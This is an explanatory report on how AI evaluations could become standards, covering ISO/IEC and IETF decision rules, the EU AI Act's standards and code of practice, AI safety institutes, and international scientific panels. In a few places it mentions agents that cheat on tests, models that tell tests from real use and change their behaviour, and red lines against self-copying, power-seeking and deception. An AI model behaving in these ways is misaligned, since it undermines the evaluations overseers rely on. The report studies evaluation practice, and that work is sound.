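| Proposal | A national body or another eligible group proposes a standard | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, and usually four or five of them promise experts |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, and the committee responds to every comment | The chair finds consensus. In case of doubt, a two-thirds vote may be enough |
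| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote, over 12 weeks | The voting rule below |
| Approval | All national bodies can vote on the final draft, over 6 weeks | The same voting rule |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish the standard | No further vote |

Committees can shorten this route. The chair may skip the committee stage, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication. A project must reach approval within 36 months, a limit that can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

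Countries choose whether to join each committee as participating members, who have to vote and contribute to the work, or as observers, who may comment and attend meetings. At the enquiry and approval stages, however, every national body can vote, even if it has taken no part in the committee.

A draft passes if it meets two conditions:

participating members' yes votes ÷ all participating members' votes ≥ 2/3

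all no votes ÷ all votes ≤ 1/4

Suppose 17 participating members vote yes and 7 vote no, and 4 observers vote yes. The draft has the support of 17 of the 24 participating members, or 71%. The no votes are 7 of 28, exactly a quarter, so it passes. If a fifth observer had voted no, the no votes would have been 8 of 29, or 28%, and the draft would have failed with the same 71% support from participating members.

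The draft would also have failed without the four observers who voted yes, because the no votes would have been 7 of 24, or 29%. Countries with no duty to send experts can therefore decide whether a standard passes.

Abstentions don't count, and neither does a no vote without technical comments. If one of the seven opponents had not submitted comments, the draft would have passed despite the fifth observer's no, with 7 opposing votes out of 28.

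The vote also does not show disagreement within each country. The Directives encourage national bodies to abstain if their own experts have not reached consensus, but a body whose experts are divided can still vote yes. The 71% is a share of countries, so we cannot tell from it what share of experts think the method works.

### Rough consensus on the internet

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, tries to make decisions without voting. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a group must answer every technical objection but need not accommodate it.

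In one of Resnick's examples, an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsy and protocol Y would be more elegant. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but they already have a lot of code similar to X and do not want to risk an untested design. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the engineer still objects, because the group has considered the point and given a reason for its choice.

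A chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion, but the volume doesn't decide the outcome. Resnick argues that a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, because if the five have found a real fault, the others have to deal with it. He also rejects agreement that comes from exhaustion, and deals in which two camps drop their objections to each other's proposals, since such deals leave the faults in both proposals unaddressed.

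The chair's judgement matters a great deal in both systems. They differ mainly in how they treat technical objections at the end of the process. Seven countries with a sound technical objection can lose an ISO/IEC ballot, and after a final draft passes, the committee can't make technical changes and keeps the comments for the next review. In the IETF, a technical error is always a valid ground for appeal, however large the majority. But Resnick wrote partly to complain that the IETF was falling short of its own ideal, and that more and more of its decisions had become indistinguishable from votes.

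IETF engineers also value "running code", meaning experience with a working product. For a specification to reach the IETF's highest level, at least two independent implementations must work together. AI evaluators could likewise have two teams build a test separately before it becomes a standard. When the Singapore and Korean institutes tried something similar, the ranking of the agents depended on whose software ran them. That result would have given a committee good reason to delay, regardless of how its members voted.

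### What SC 42's standards leave untested

In 2017 ISO and IEC set up a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes it as the most active and best-established international body in the field. Its publications cover topics including terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) places standards below laws and above assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. A law might require a hiring tool to be fair. A standard would then set requirements for fairness, a procedure would describe how to test for it, software would do the calculation, and a certifier would confirm the result.

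SC 42's best-known document, ISO/IEC 42001, is a 2023 management standard for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign clear responsibilities, assess risks and effects on the public, and audit itself. It also has to plan how it will test its systems, but 42001 doesn't prescribe a particular test or pass mark. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, is for the bodies that certify organisations against 42001. It covers what their auditors need to know and how they should conduct an audit.

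If a company sells hospitals a model for spotting dangerous drug combinations, an auditor using 42001 would ask whether the company has a testing procedure, keeps the results and acts on failures. The auditor would not need to check how many dangerous combinations the model misses. Two certified companies could sell models with very different error rates, because each chose its own criteria.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received a 42001 certificate. The certificate is useful evidence about how the company manages its work, and a well-run company is probably more likely to notice when something goes wrong. But a regulator cannot use it to determine how often one of Anthropic's models can break into a network.

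Agarwal and Nene also list standards for testing. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers the performance of classifiers, which sort items into categories. Others cover the robustness of neural networks, image recognition and fairness. These standards can prevent misleading claims. If 10 scans in 1,000 show a tumour, a model that calls every scan healthy is 99% accurate but finds no tumours. A standard can require the tester to report the share of tumours found as well as the accuracy.

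These methods suit systems that do one defined task. Someone testing an AI agent on a network attack also has to decide how many tokens to allow and how to score an attempt in which the agent cheats, and standards for classifiers don't help with either decision.

### Why Europe's standards were late

In the European Union, a voluntary standard can have considerable legal weight. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that follows a harmonised standard can be presumed to meet the corresponding duty, but only after the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks that the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

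JTC 21, a committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 and wanted them by 30 April 2025, but they were not ready.

Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives several reasons. The work was complex, the timetable was already tight, and the standards bodies had limited resources. JTC 21 also had to find agreement within one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Finally, the AI Act contained requirements that existing international work did not cover. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is mainly about how an organisation manages its own risks and objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

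In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up standards development by allowing a draft that passed the Enquiry, the stage at which national members vote and comment, to skip the usual Formal Vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from the Enquiry would then wait for the next version. A serious fault that an expert pointed out during the Enquiry could therefore remain in the published standard.

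The law firm CMS reports that a smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. It also says that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC replied, in effect, that the Enquiry remained open to everyone and that the measure was exceptional and temporary. The critics had the better argument about quality, because an opportunity to comment is less useful if nobody has to act on the comments before publication. But companies needed some guidance before their legal duties began.

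EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to reach the Enquiry, as Smith reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. It may not have used the shortcut, because CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the standard as taking legal effect on 14 October 2026.

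By then, EU legislators had postponed the duties themselves. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026):

| What was due | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21's standards | 30 April 2025 | Members approved EN 18286 in mid-2026, with other standards to follow |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
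| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires companies to have procedures for testing their systems, among other things. EVS, Estonia's standards body, calls it one of the first building blocks and lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the areas that standards will cover. As with 42001, the committee agreed on how a company should organise its work before agreeing on how well a system should perform. That order is understandable, because even companies as different as a bank and a toy maker can keep similar records, though they cannot use the same test.

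### A code that asks for the state of the art

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a different part of the AI Act. Until harmonised standards exist for them, companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office wrote and published the code in July 2025, after several rounds of comments from roughly a thousand participants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

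The experts who led the work settled the final wording, so the code did not need two-thirds approval. This made it faster to write than a standard and gave a small group more influence over the text, although the Commission and the member states still had to assess the result.

For the models that could pose the most serious risks, the code asks for evaluations that are at least "state of the art". By this it means the forefront of research and practice, which may be ahead of what most companies do. It also asks for rigour of three kinds:

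- Internal validity means that the result is correct for the test itself. A model should not fail a hacking task because the instructions gave the wrong file name.
- External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Success on a simulated network should indicate something about real networks.
- Reproducibility means that another team can get the same result with the same method.

Unlike a detailed standard, this wording doesn't go out of date. If a standard had fixed the token limit used in the International Network's 2025 agent tests, companies following it would now underestimate newer models, whereas a company bound by the code would have to raise the limit.

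The state of the art is hard to determine because experts often disagree about it, and a company may honestly consider its own method the best available. The requirement for external validity is harder still, because researchers have very little evidence linking test scores to what models later do in the world. A regulator can reasonably ask a company to explain its evidence, but the company's signature doesn't prove that the evidence is adequate.

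### Who sits on the committees

SC 42 has around 40 participating countries and more than 20 observers. Each participating country has one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. ISO's public page for the committee lists the countries but not their experts' employers.

JTC 21's membership is better documented. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, published an analysis of 143 members:

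| Background | Share of the 143 members |
|---|---|
| Companies and consultancies | 55% |
| Civil society | 9% |
| Everyone else, including academics and public bodies | 36% |

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms. The figures come from a group with a strong view on the subject, and they count people rather than votes. The national standards bodies cast the votes and are supposed to consult all the interests in their country first, so a majority of seats does not amount to a majority of votes.

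Companies still have considerable influence, because the people who write a draft decide what the countries vote on. At ISO and IEC, experts in working groups act in a personal capacity, but somebody has to pay for their time and travel. A large company can spare several employees for three years of meetings and take part in several countries through its national branches. A disability charity with five staff may struggle to send one person. Outside organisations can contribute to a committee as liaisons and nominate experts, but they cannot vote.

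A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerns how open this process is. The complainant had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and about the range of experts on JTC 21, and met officials in January 2025 to discuss both.

In December 2025, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, responded to some of these worries in their Seoul Statement. They promised to consider AI's social effects as well as technical questions, give more attention to human rights, include more kinds of people, and help countries build expertise. The statement does not change who votes or who pays for experts' time. Paying for the charity's travel would probably affect a draft more than a general promise of inclusion.

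Industry can help write good standards despite this imbalance. Engineers at AI companies know a great deal about how models fail, and a committee without them would make avoidable mistakes. Their influence is more worrying when a committee decides how much outsiders may see or how strict a test must be, because their employers bear the burden of those requirements.

### Turning research into shared practice

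The best argument for standards bodies is that they can turn a research finding into a practice that thousands of people follow in the same way. In the International Network's first joint exercise, the institutes had to compare code to find out why their scores on the same maths test differed. A standard could specify details such as length limits in advance, so a small evaluator in Nairobi would not have to rediscover the problem.

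Standards also give buyers and regulators something definite to ask for. A hospital could require in a contract that any evaluation state the model version, the settings and the number of attempts, even if it employs no one who knows why these matter.

This argument works only if the research has reached a usable answer. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* summarises a plan from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The plan lists shared testing practices among the subjects ready for standards, and methods for explaining a model's internal workings among those that need more scientific work first. A committee that lacks a good method can still agree on a text, and readers may then assume that the science is settled.

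### Value choices under a technical name

Many disputes about AI standards concern values as well as methods. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, a hiring tool that makes no mistakes would select exactly those 80 people. The tool is perfectly fair if fairness means treating equally qualified people alike, but it does badly if fairness means selecting men and women at similar rates, because it selects women only 60% as often as men.

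No tool can satisfy both definitions here. To select the same number of men and women, a tool would have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women. Someone might still prefer equal numbers, for instance because women have had fewer chances to qualify. A committee that makes one of these measures the standard takes a side in a political argument, even if the standard contains only formulas.

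*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that companies and governments often describe AI evaluations as if they were standards. People associate standards with technical work, consensus and recognised experts, so a company's own benchmark gains authority without going through any such process. Decisions then move from the political process, and from experts in fields such as civil rights and privacy, to AI experts.

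One of Abdu and Jacobs's examples is a safety leaderboard on Hugging Face, where users can tick boxes for "Ethics", "Fairness" and "Privacy". Each box turns a contested idea into a score. Abdu and Jacobs do not object to standards as such, and note that standards and evaluations have long been connected in other technical fields.

Their criticism is a good reason to ask how a test became accepted. It also suggests a defence of formal standards bodies, because their committees have to answer comments, count votes and hear appeals, while a company publishing a benchmark does not. In the EU, the Commission also reviews a standard before giving it legal weight. Public access is improving too. ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards, but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards.

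These safeguards help less if the people affected never hear about a draft. A better division of labour would leave value choices to legislators wherever possible. A legislature could decide which kind of fairness a hiring tool must meet, and a committee could then work out how to measure it. But legislators often leave such choices open because they can't agree, and the committee then has to choose or produce a standard too vague to use. If it chooses, it should at least say so openly.

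### The risk of freezing weak methods

Once a method becomes a standard, companies build software around it, auditors learn it, and contracts refer to it. Replacing it then costs money, even if everyone knows the method is poor. ISO/IEC allow the first edition of a standard to stand for up to five years before a review. If the committee confirms the standard, the next review can be up to 12 years away. A committee may start a revision sooner, but the new edition has to go through drafting and voting again.

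Law can make the problem worse. If a regulator accepts compliance with a standard as enough, a company has little reason to run a better test that might produce an unfavorable result. An evaluator who prefers a newer method may also have to explain why it departs from the official one.

Supporters of early standards can point out that ISO and IEC have lighter documents for unsettled subjects:

| Document | Approval by participating members | When it suits | Limits |
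|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Specification | Two-thirds of those voting | The subject is still developing | Rival specifications can exist side by side |
| Publicly Available Specification | A simple majority of those voting | There is an urgent need | It lasts six years at most, unless the committee converts it into another kind of document |
| Technical Report | A simple majority of those voting | The committee wants to share information | It cannot contain requirements or recommendations |

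This answers part of the objection well, because two schools of thought could each publish a specification for testing agents, and users could compare them. But official status may still mislead outsiders, such as buyers who see "ISO" on the cover and don't know that a Technical Specification means the subject is still unsettled.

Committees can standardise reporting fairly safely, because a requirement to state the token limit, for example, remains useful when the limit changes. A fixed token limit, question set or pass mark will become outdated much faster. Committees should therefore start with what evaluators must disclose, and add test procedures once separate teams can get similar results from them.

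### Drafts from AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes could help with both speed and expertise, because they employ people who test advanced models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests three groups of countries through which they might work. It rates each for how fast it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its decisions, and how much expertise it has:

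| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the EU, which signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for the most capable models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A global group like SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

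The ratings are judgements, and SC 42's expertise score seems too low, since its members can nominate whichever experts they like. Still, the table shows why one body is unlikely to do everything well. A small group of similar countries can move quickly, but the rest of the world has less reason to accept the result.

Institutes could write drafts and SC 42 could decide on them. NIST, which houses the US institute, began a pilot of this kind in 2025. It collects ideas from the public, writes a "zero draft" and offers it to standards bodies as a starting point. Its guidance on benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, could provide material for such a draft.

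ISO/IEC's rules also let a committee adopt a document published by an outside organisation. The chair can start an eight-week ballot to make it a Publicly Available Specification, and a simple majority is enough to approve it. The International Network's guidance for third-party evaluators could in principle become an official document this way within months, but it would have to be converted or withdrawn within six years.

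Such a shortcut would give whoever writes the draft a lot of influence. Members of SC 42 could reject or amend the draft, but people who edit a text usually accept most of its assumptions. If the draft covered only tests of what models can do, someone concerned about hiring tools would first have to persuade the committee that the draft left something out.

Government institutes also answer to politicians. In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and described it as "pro-innovation". Abdu and Jacobs note that the government's AI Action Plan also called for using American influence in standards bodies to promote approaches that reflect "American values". Other countries might reasonably consider these aims when they read the next American draft.

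A committee can guard against this by asking for evidence along with the draft standard. Institutes from two countries with different interests could each run the proposed test on the same models, using their own software, and publish both sets of scores before the ballot. The voting countries would then know how closely the results agreed, regardless of who wrote the draft.

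## International institutes and scientific panels on AI

AI safety institutes test models, while scientific panels review published research and report what researchers know, how sure they are and where they disagree. If two institutes report different scores, they can rerun the test, but a panel can only describe the difference and wait for someone to explain it.

Governments have often promoted international AI institutes and scientific panels at the same meetings. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, one "Trust in AI" track covered both the International Network and a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*.

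### From Seoul to San Diego

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU said they intended their institutes to work together. Some governments also made bilateral arrangements. For example, ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* announced closer links between the two countries' institutes as part of a "growing network".

The International Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join, while Kenya joined without having signed. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, where they removed "Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on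 AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Company leaders and civil society groups joined them in Seoul in July 2026, and UK AISI reports that they discussed the difficulties of testing agents.

The coordinator helps shape the Network's work but has no announced power to make a member run a test or accept a result. The Network has no known budget of its own. Each government pays for its own institute, which probably helps explain why the same few institutes ran the models in all the joint exercises.

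China is not a member, although it signed the declaration of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. In early 2025 Chinese universities and research bodies launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Institutes elsewhere can still test Chinese models that anyone can download. In September 2025 the US institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and concluded that they lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The same result from a Chinese institute repeating the tests would have been much better evidence than agreement from an American ally.

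### Where the institutes find their staff

No institute is known to publish full figures on where its staff came from and where they went next. The available information covers budgets, total staff and the careers of a few senior people.

| Institute | Where it sits | Published size or funding | Where some of its leaders came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The science and technology ministry | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the intelligence agency GCHQ |
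| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | NIST | Up to $10 million in its first budget | OpenAI and the White House |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy officers | The Commission |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | A government agency for information technology | A joint effort of several ministries and agencies | An insurance company |
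| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | A state research institute for electronics | Planned for about 30 staff | A university |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the research centre that hosts it | The same university |

The draft Great American AI Act would give the US institute $100 million a year and put it in charge of licensing the outside bodies that audit AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

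Movement between companies and institutes is easiest to see in the UK and the US. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US institute, had worked at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit from which METR later separated. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, came from the White House and joined Anthropic in 2025. The first heads of the Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes had not worked at the leading AI companies. A common former employer is therefore less likely to explain agreement between the UK and Korean institutes than agreement between the UK and US institutes.

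People who move from AI companies to government institutes bring their methods with them. Someone who has spent years getting models to perform well at a company can show an institute's testers why a weak prompt makes a model look harmless. A government that refused to hire such people would probably run worse tests.

They may also have loyalties, and a job that a tester hopes to get may influence them more than one they have left. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, compares the recent flow of outside experts into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they oversee. He writes that a junior economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics or philosophy, and that access to unreleased systems may tempt people even more than the pay. His examples are academics and a former White House adviser. Institute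 testers face much the same temptations, but his examples do not show that any tester has softened a report.

If staff bring methods but not loyalties from their former employers, a former OpenAI researcher should be no gentler with OpenAI's models than with Anthropic's. An institute could check this by removing the developer's name from transcripts and giving them to two groups of scorers, one with ties to the company and one without. It could also compare how testers describe the models of companies they later join. At the IMF, researchers could link officials' training to the conditions they set because they had hundreds of career histories. There is good reason to think that staff who move between companies and institutes spread methods, but there will be no good measure of whether they also spread loyalties until the institutes publish similar records.

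### What the change of name means

The UK government said the Network's new name reflected its "evolving priorities" and would help the science of measurement keep pace with AI. On this account, the members narrowed the name to what they could agree on. Institutes can compare scores on a hacking test even if their governments disagree about whether to regulate AI companies.

Critics can point to signs of a retreat from safety. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts speeches that two US vice presidents gave at AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris called for attention to the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity. In February 2025 JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He also warned against excessive regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. Neither the US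 nor the UK signed the summit's declaration, and both later replaced "Safety" in their institutes' names, the UK within days. The announcement of the Network's new name mentions trust, adoption and growth but not severe harm.

The clearest sign of retreat came before the name change, when the Paris summit ended without agreement on the thresholds at which an AI model's risks would become severe. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU had agreed at the Seoul summit to propose such thresholds.

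However, the Network had focused on measurement from the start, and the UK institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities after the change. Governments also remained concerned about dangerous models. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay releasing GPT-5.6 to the general public because of cyber risks. According to Hashim, two White House offices reportedly made the decision, and the government had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release.

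The Network, at least, seems to have narrowed its work rather than retreated from it. Its members have agreed to improve the tests and left each government to decide what to do with the results. This keeps the US in the Network, but it also means that no member is responsible for working out with the others which results should stop a release.

### How the climate panel reaches agreement

Most plans for an international panel on AI borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. The panel does no research of its own. Its authors assess published work in several steps:

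1. Governments agree on an outline of the report.
2. Governments and other organisations nominate experts. The panel's bureau then selects authors for their expertise and, as Bommasani explains, for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.
3. The authors write a draft, and outside experts comment on it. Governments and experts then comment on a second draft. Review editors check that the authors have considered every comment.
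4. Government delegates go through a short summary line by line, with the authors present. The delegates have to accept each sentence, and the authors have to confirm that it matches the full report.

The scale is considerable. The 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who received more than 78,000 comments.

The authors do not vote on the science. When they cannot agree, they can describe the competing interpretations or use graded terms to express their uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they use terms with fixed meanings:

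| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

AI evaluators could use the same terms. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If every success rate was equally plausible before the test, there is now about a 98% chance that the true rate is above 10% and about an 89% chance that it is below 50%. An author could write that the model is extremely likely to succeed more than one time in ten on this test, and likely to succeed less than half the time. A minister would learn more from this than from "3 in 10" and would be less likely to mistake 30% for the exact success rate.

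Distinguishing evidence from agreement would be even more useful. Evaluators who trained together might all believe that success on a simulated network predicts success on a real one. Under the IPCC's system, they would have to report high agreement but limited evidence.

### What the climate panel's agreement costs

The IPCC completed six rounds of assessment between 1990 and 2023, about one every six and a half years. Its wording on the human causes of climate change became firmer slowly. In 1995 the panel wrote that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence". In 2001 it concluded that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it raised this to very likely. In 2013 it concluded that human influence was extremely likely to be the main cause, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal" for the first time. Most of the delay reflected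 real uncertainty, which narrowed as measurements and models improved.

Line-by-line approval can add another kind of caution. In 1995 delegates argued at length over which adjective to put before "human influence". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for weaker wording, and the delegates settled on "discernible". In 2014 the full report on reducing emissions included charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, but governments removed them from the summary.

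Authors can be cautious even without pressure from governments. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but the range left out faster flow from the ice sheets because scientists did not understand it well enough. Readers could easily mistake the top of the range for the worst case. The next report included some of this effect and gave higher projections.

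Careful review also misses some errors. The 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change included a badly sourced claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. After the panel admitted the error in 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the panel's chair asked an outside council of science academies to review the panel's procedures.

Government approval delays a panel's reports, but it also makes it hard for governments to reject findings that their own delegates have accepted. Climate negotiators, for example, did not have to start each meeting by arguing about whether the planet was warming. An AI panel without government approval can publish faster and use plainer words, but a government that dislikes its conclusions can ignore them more easily.

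### Four groups of scientists on AI

At least four international efforts have tried to state what scientists agree on about advanced AI. They differ most in who chooses the authors.

| Body | Who chooses the authors | What happens to dissent | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair leads a group of invited writers. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on the text | The report describes the questions on which experts disagree | AI systems are improving quickly but unevenly, and methods of managing their risks can still fail |
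| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them | The resolution that created the panel says much more about who may join than about how to record dissent | To publish a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it |
| Singapore Consensus | A planning committee of scientists wrote a first draft and invited others to a conference | Participants could comment, but the text lists common priorities and not minority views | Research should cover how to build safe systems, how to assess them and how to keep control of them after release |
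| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The organisers invite a small group of senior scientists | Anyone who disagrees can decline to sign | "Red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval |

Chinese scientists have taken part in all four, so researchers have been able to meet in groups where the institutes do not.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026) involved more than 100 experts, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. It finds that AI systems can autonomously complete some software tasks that would take a programmer several hours, but still fail at some seemingly simple ones. The most important finding for evaluators is that some models can now distinguish a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly.

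The report does not require its sources to be peer reviewed, so it can include recent work in a fast-moving field. According to Bommasani, the writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limits. However, relying on the writers' judgment gives the people who choose them more influence over which evidence counts.

The UN panel has the most formal mandate but a serious political weakness. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Before the panel formed, Bommasani warned that remarks by President Trump might jeopardize its role. The panel's findings about American companies' models will have less effect if the US government does not accept that the panel should exist.

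The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants, including researchers from Chinese universities and American AI companies. They agreed on what to study, which is easier than agreeing on the answers. Two scientists can both want better tests for deception even if one thinks deception is common in current models and the other thinks it is rare. The document also identifies work that competitors have reason to share, much as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents.

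The Dialogues went further on policy at their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, where Chinese and Western scientists named five red lines: self-copying, seeking power, helping to build weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Each still needs a test that shows when a model has crossed it. Outsiders also can't tell from a list of signatories how many people read a statement and refused to sign it.

These four results are not independent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, belongs to the UN panel, sat on the Singapore planning committee and helped to convene the Dialogues. Organisers have good reason to invite him, since he is one of the most cited researchers in the field. Several of his colleagues also appear in more than one of the groups.

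### A conference that could lead consensus

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, divides the scientific contribution to policy into producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus. Universities and companies produce evidence about AI, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but when he wrote, he found no established process for forming a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, to do this work. It meets every year and received more than 25,000 papers in 2025.

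He argues that such a process needs legitimacy among scientists, which means that experts take part and can join easily, and credibility with outsiders, who have to believe that nobody forced the agreement. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, and the conference already runs an online system for public reviews and has a reputation few scientific venues can match. AI summits attract more attention but depend on politics, and other AI conferences draw on fewer parts of the field. He thinks competing attempts at consensus could do harm by splitting researchers into separate groups.

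The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" evaluations, so a regulator might want to know which evaluation methods experts agree on. NeurIPS could find out by using the climate panel's method, which would mean calling for nominations, choosing a group of authors and publishing their draft for comment. The authors might find high agreement that a hacking test should let the model use tools, but low agreement on how to score a model that cheats. A regulator could then require hacking tests to allow tools, and ask for results under each scoring rule.

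Bommasani expects two objections. The first is that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that the aim is not agreement on everything and that a good process would make room for debate and uncertainty, which is convincing for narrow questions such as the use of tools. The second is that policy is not the business of a scientific conference, but NeurIPS already does more than publish papers, since it has ethics reviews and a checklist for reproducible research.

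Industry influence is a harder problem. Bommasani acknowledges that many NeurIPS attendees come from AI companies, that the conference's leaders have ties to industry, and that it relies heavily on industry money. He believes NeurIPS can manage this as it handles conflicts of interest in paper review. Those rules exclude reviewers who have ties to a paper's author. They would help much less with a question that affects every AI company, such as how much access outside evaluators should have, because most of the suitable people may have ties to at least one of those companies.

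The conference also represents machine learning much better than it does other relevant fields. Few psychometricians, security engineers or people who have seen AI systems fail in hospitals or job centres attend NeurIPS, and an open invitation may not bring them.

Regulators should not treat acceptance at the NeurIPS conference as a sign of consensus. In 2021 NeurIPS had two committees separately review the same several hundred papers, and they made different decisions on 23% of them. If the disagreements were evenly divided, about 11.5% of all the papers were accepted by the first committee and rejected by the second, and another 11.5% the reverse. With a total acceptance rate of about 23%, each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. A consensus process would have to be much more deliberate than NeurIPS paper selection.

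A trial on a few narrow questions would be worthwhile, provided at least half the authors came from outside machine learning and the conference published every unresolved objection. If the conference could not find enough authors without close ties to the companies, that would also be useful for regulators to know.

### The Paris appeal of November 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call to control the most advanced AI models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. They wanted mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

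On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about fifty political leaders, company executives and researchers, some of them by video. The meeting produced a voluntary declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) gives the signatories that the Canadian prime minister's office announced:

| Group | Signatories |
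|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Civil society and research groups | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

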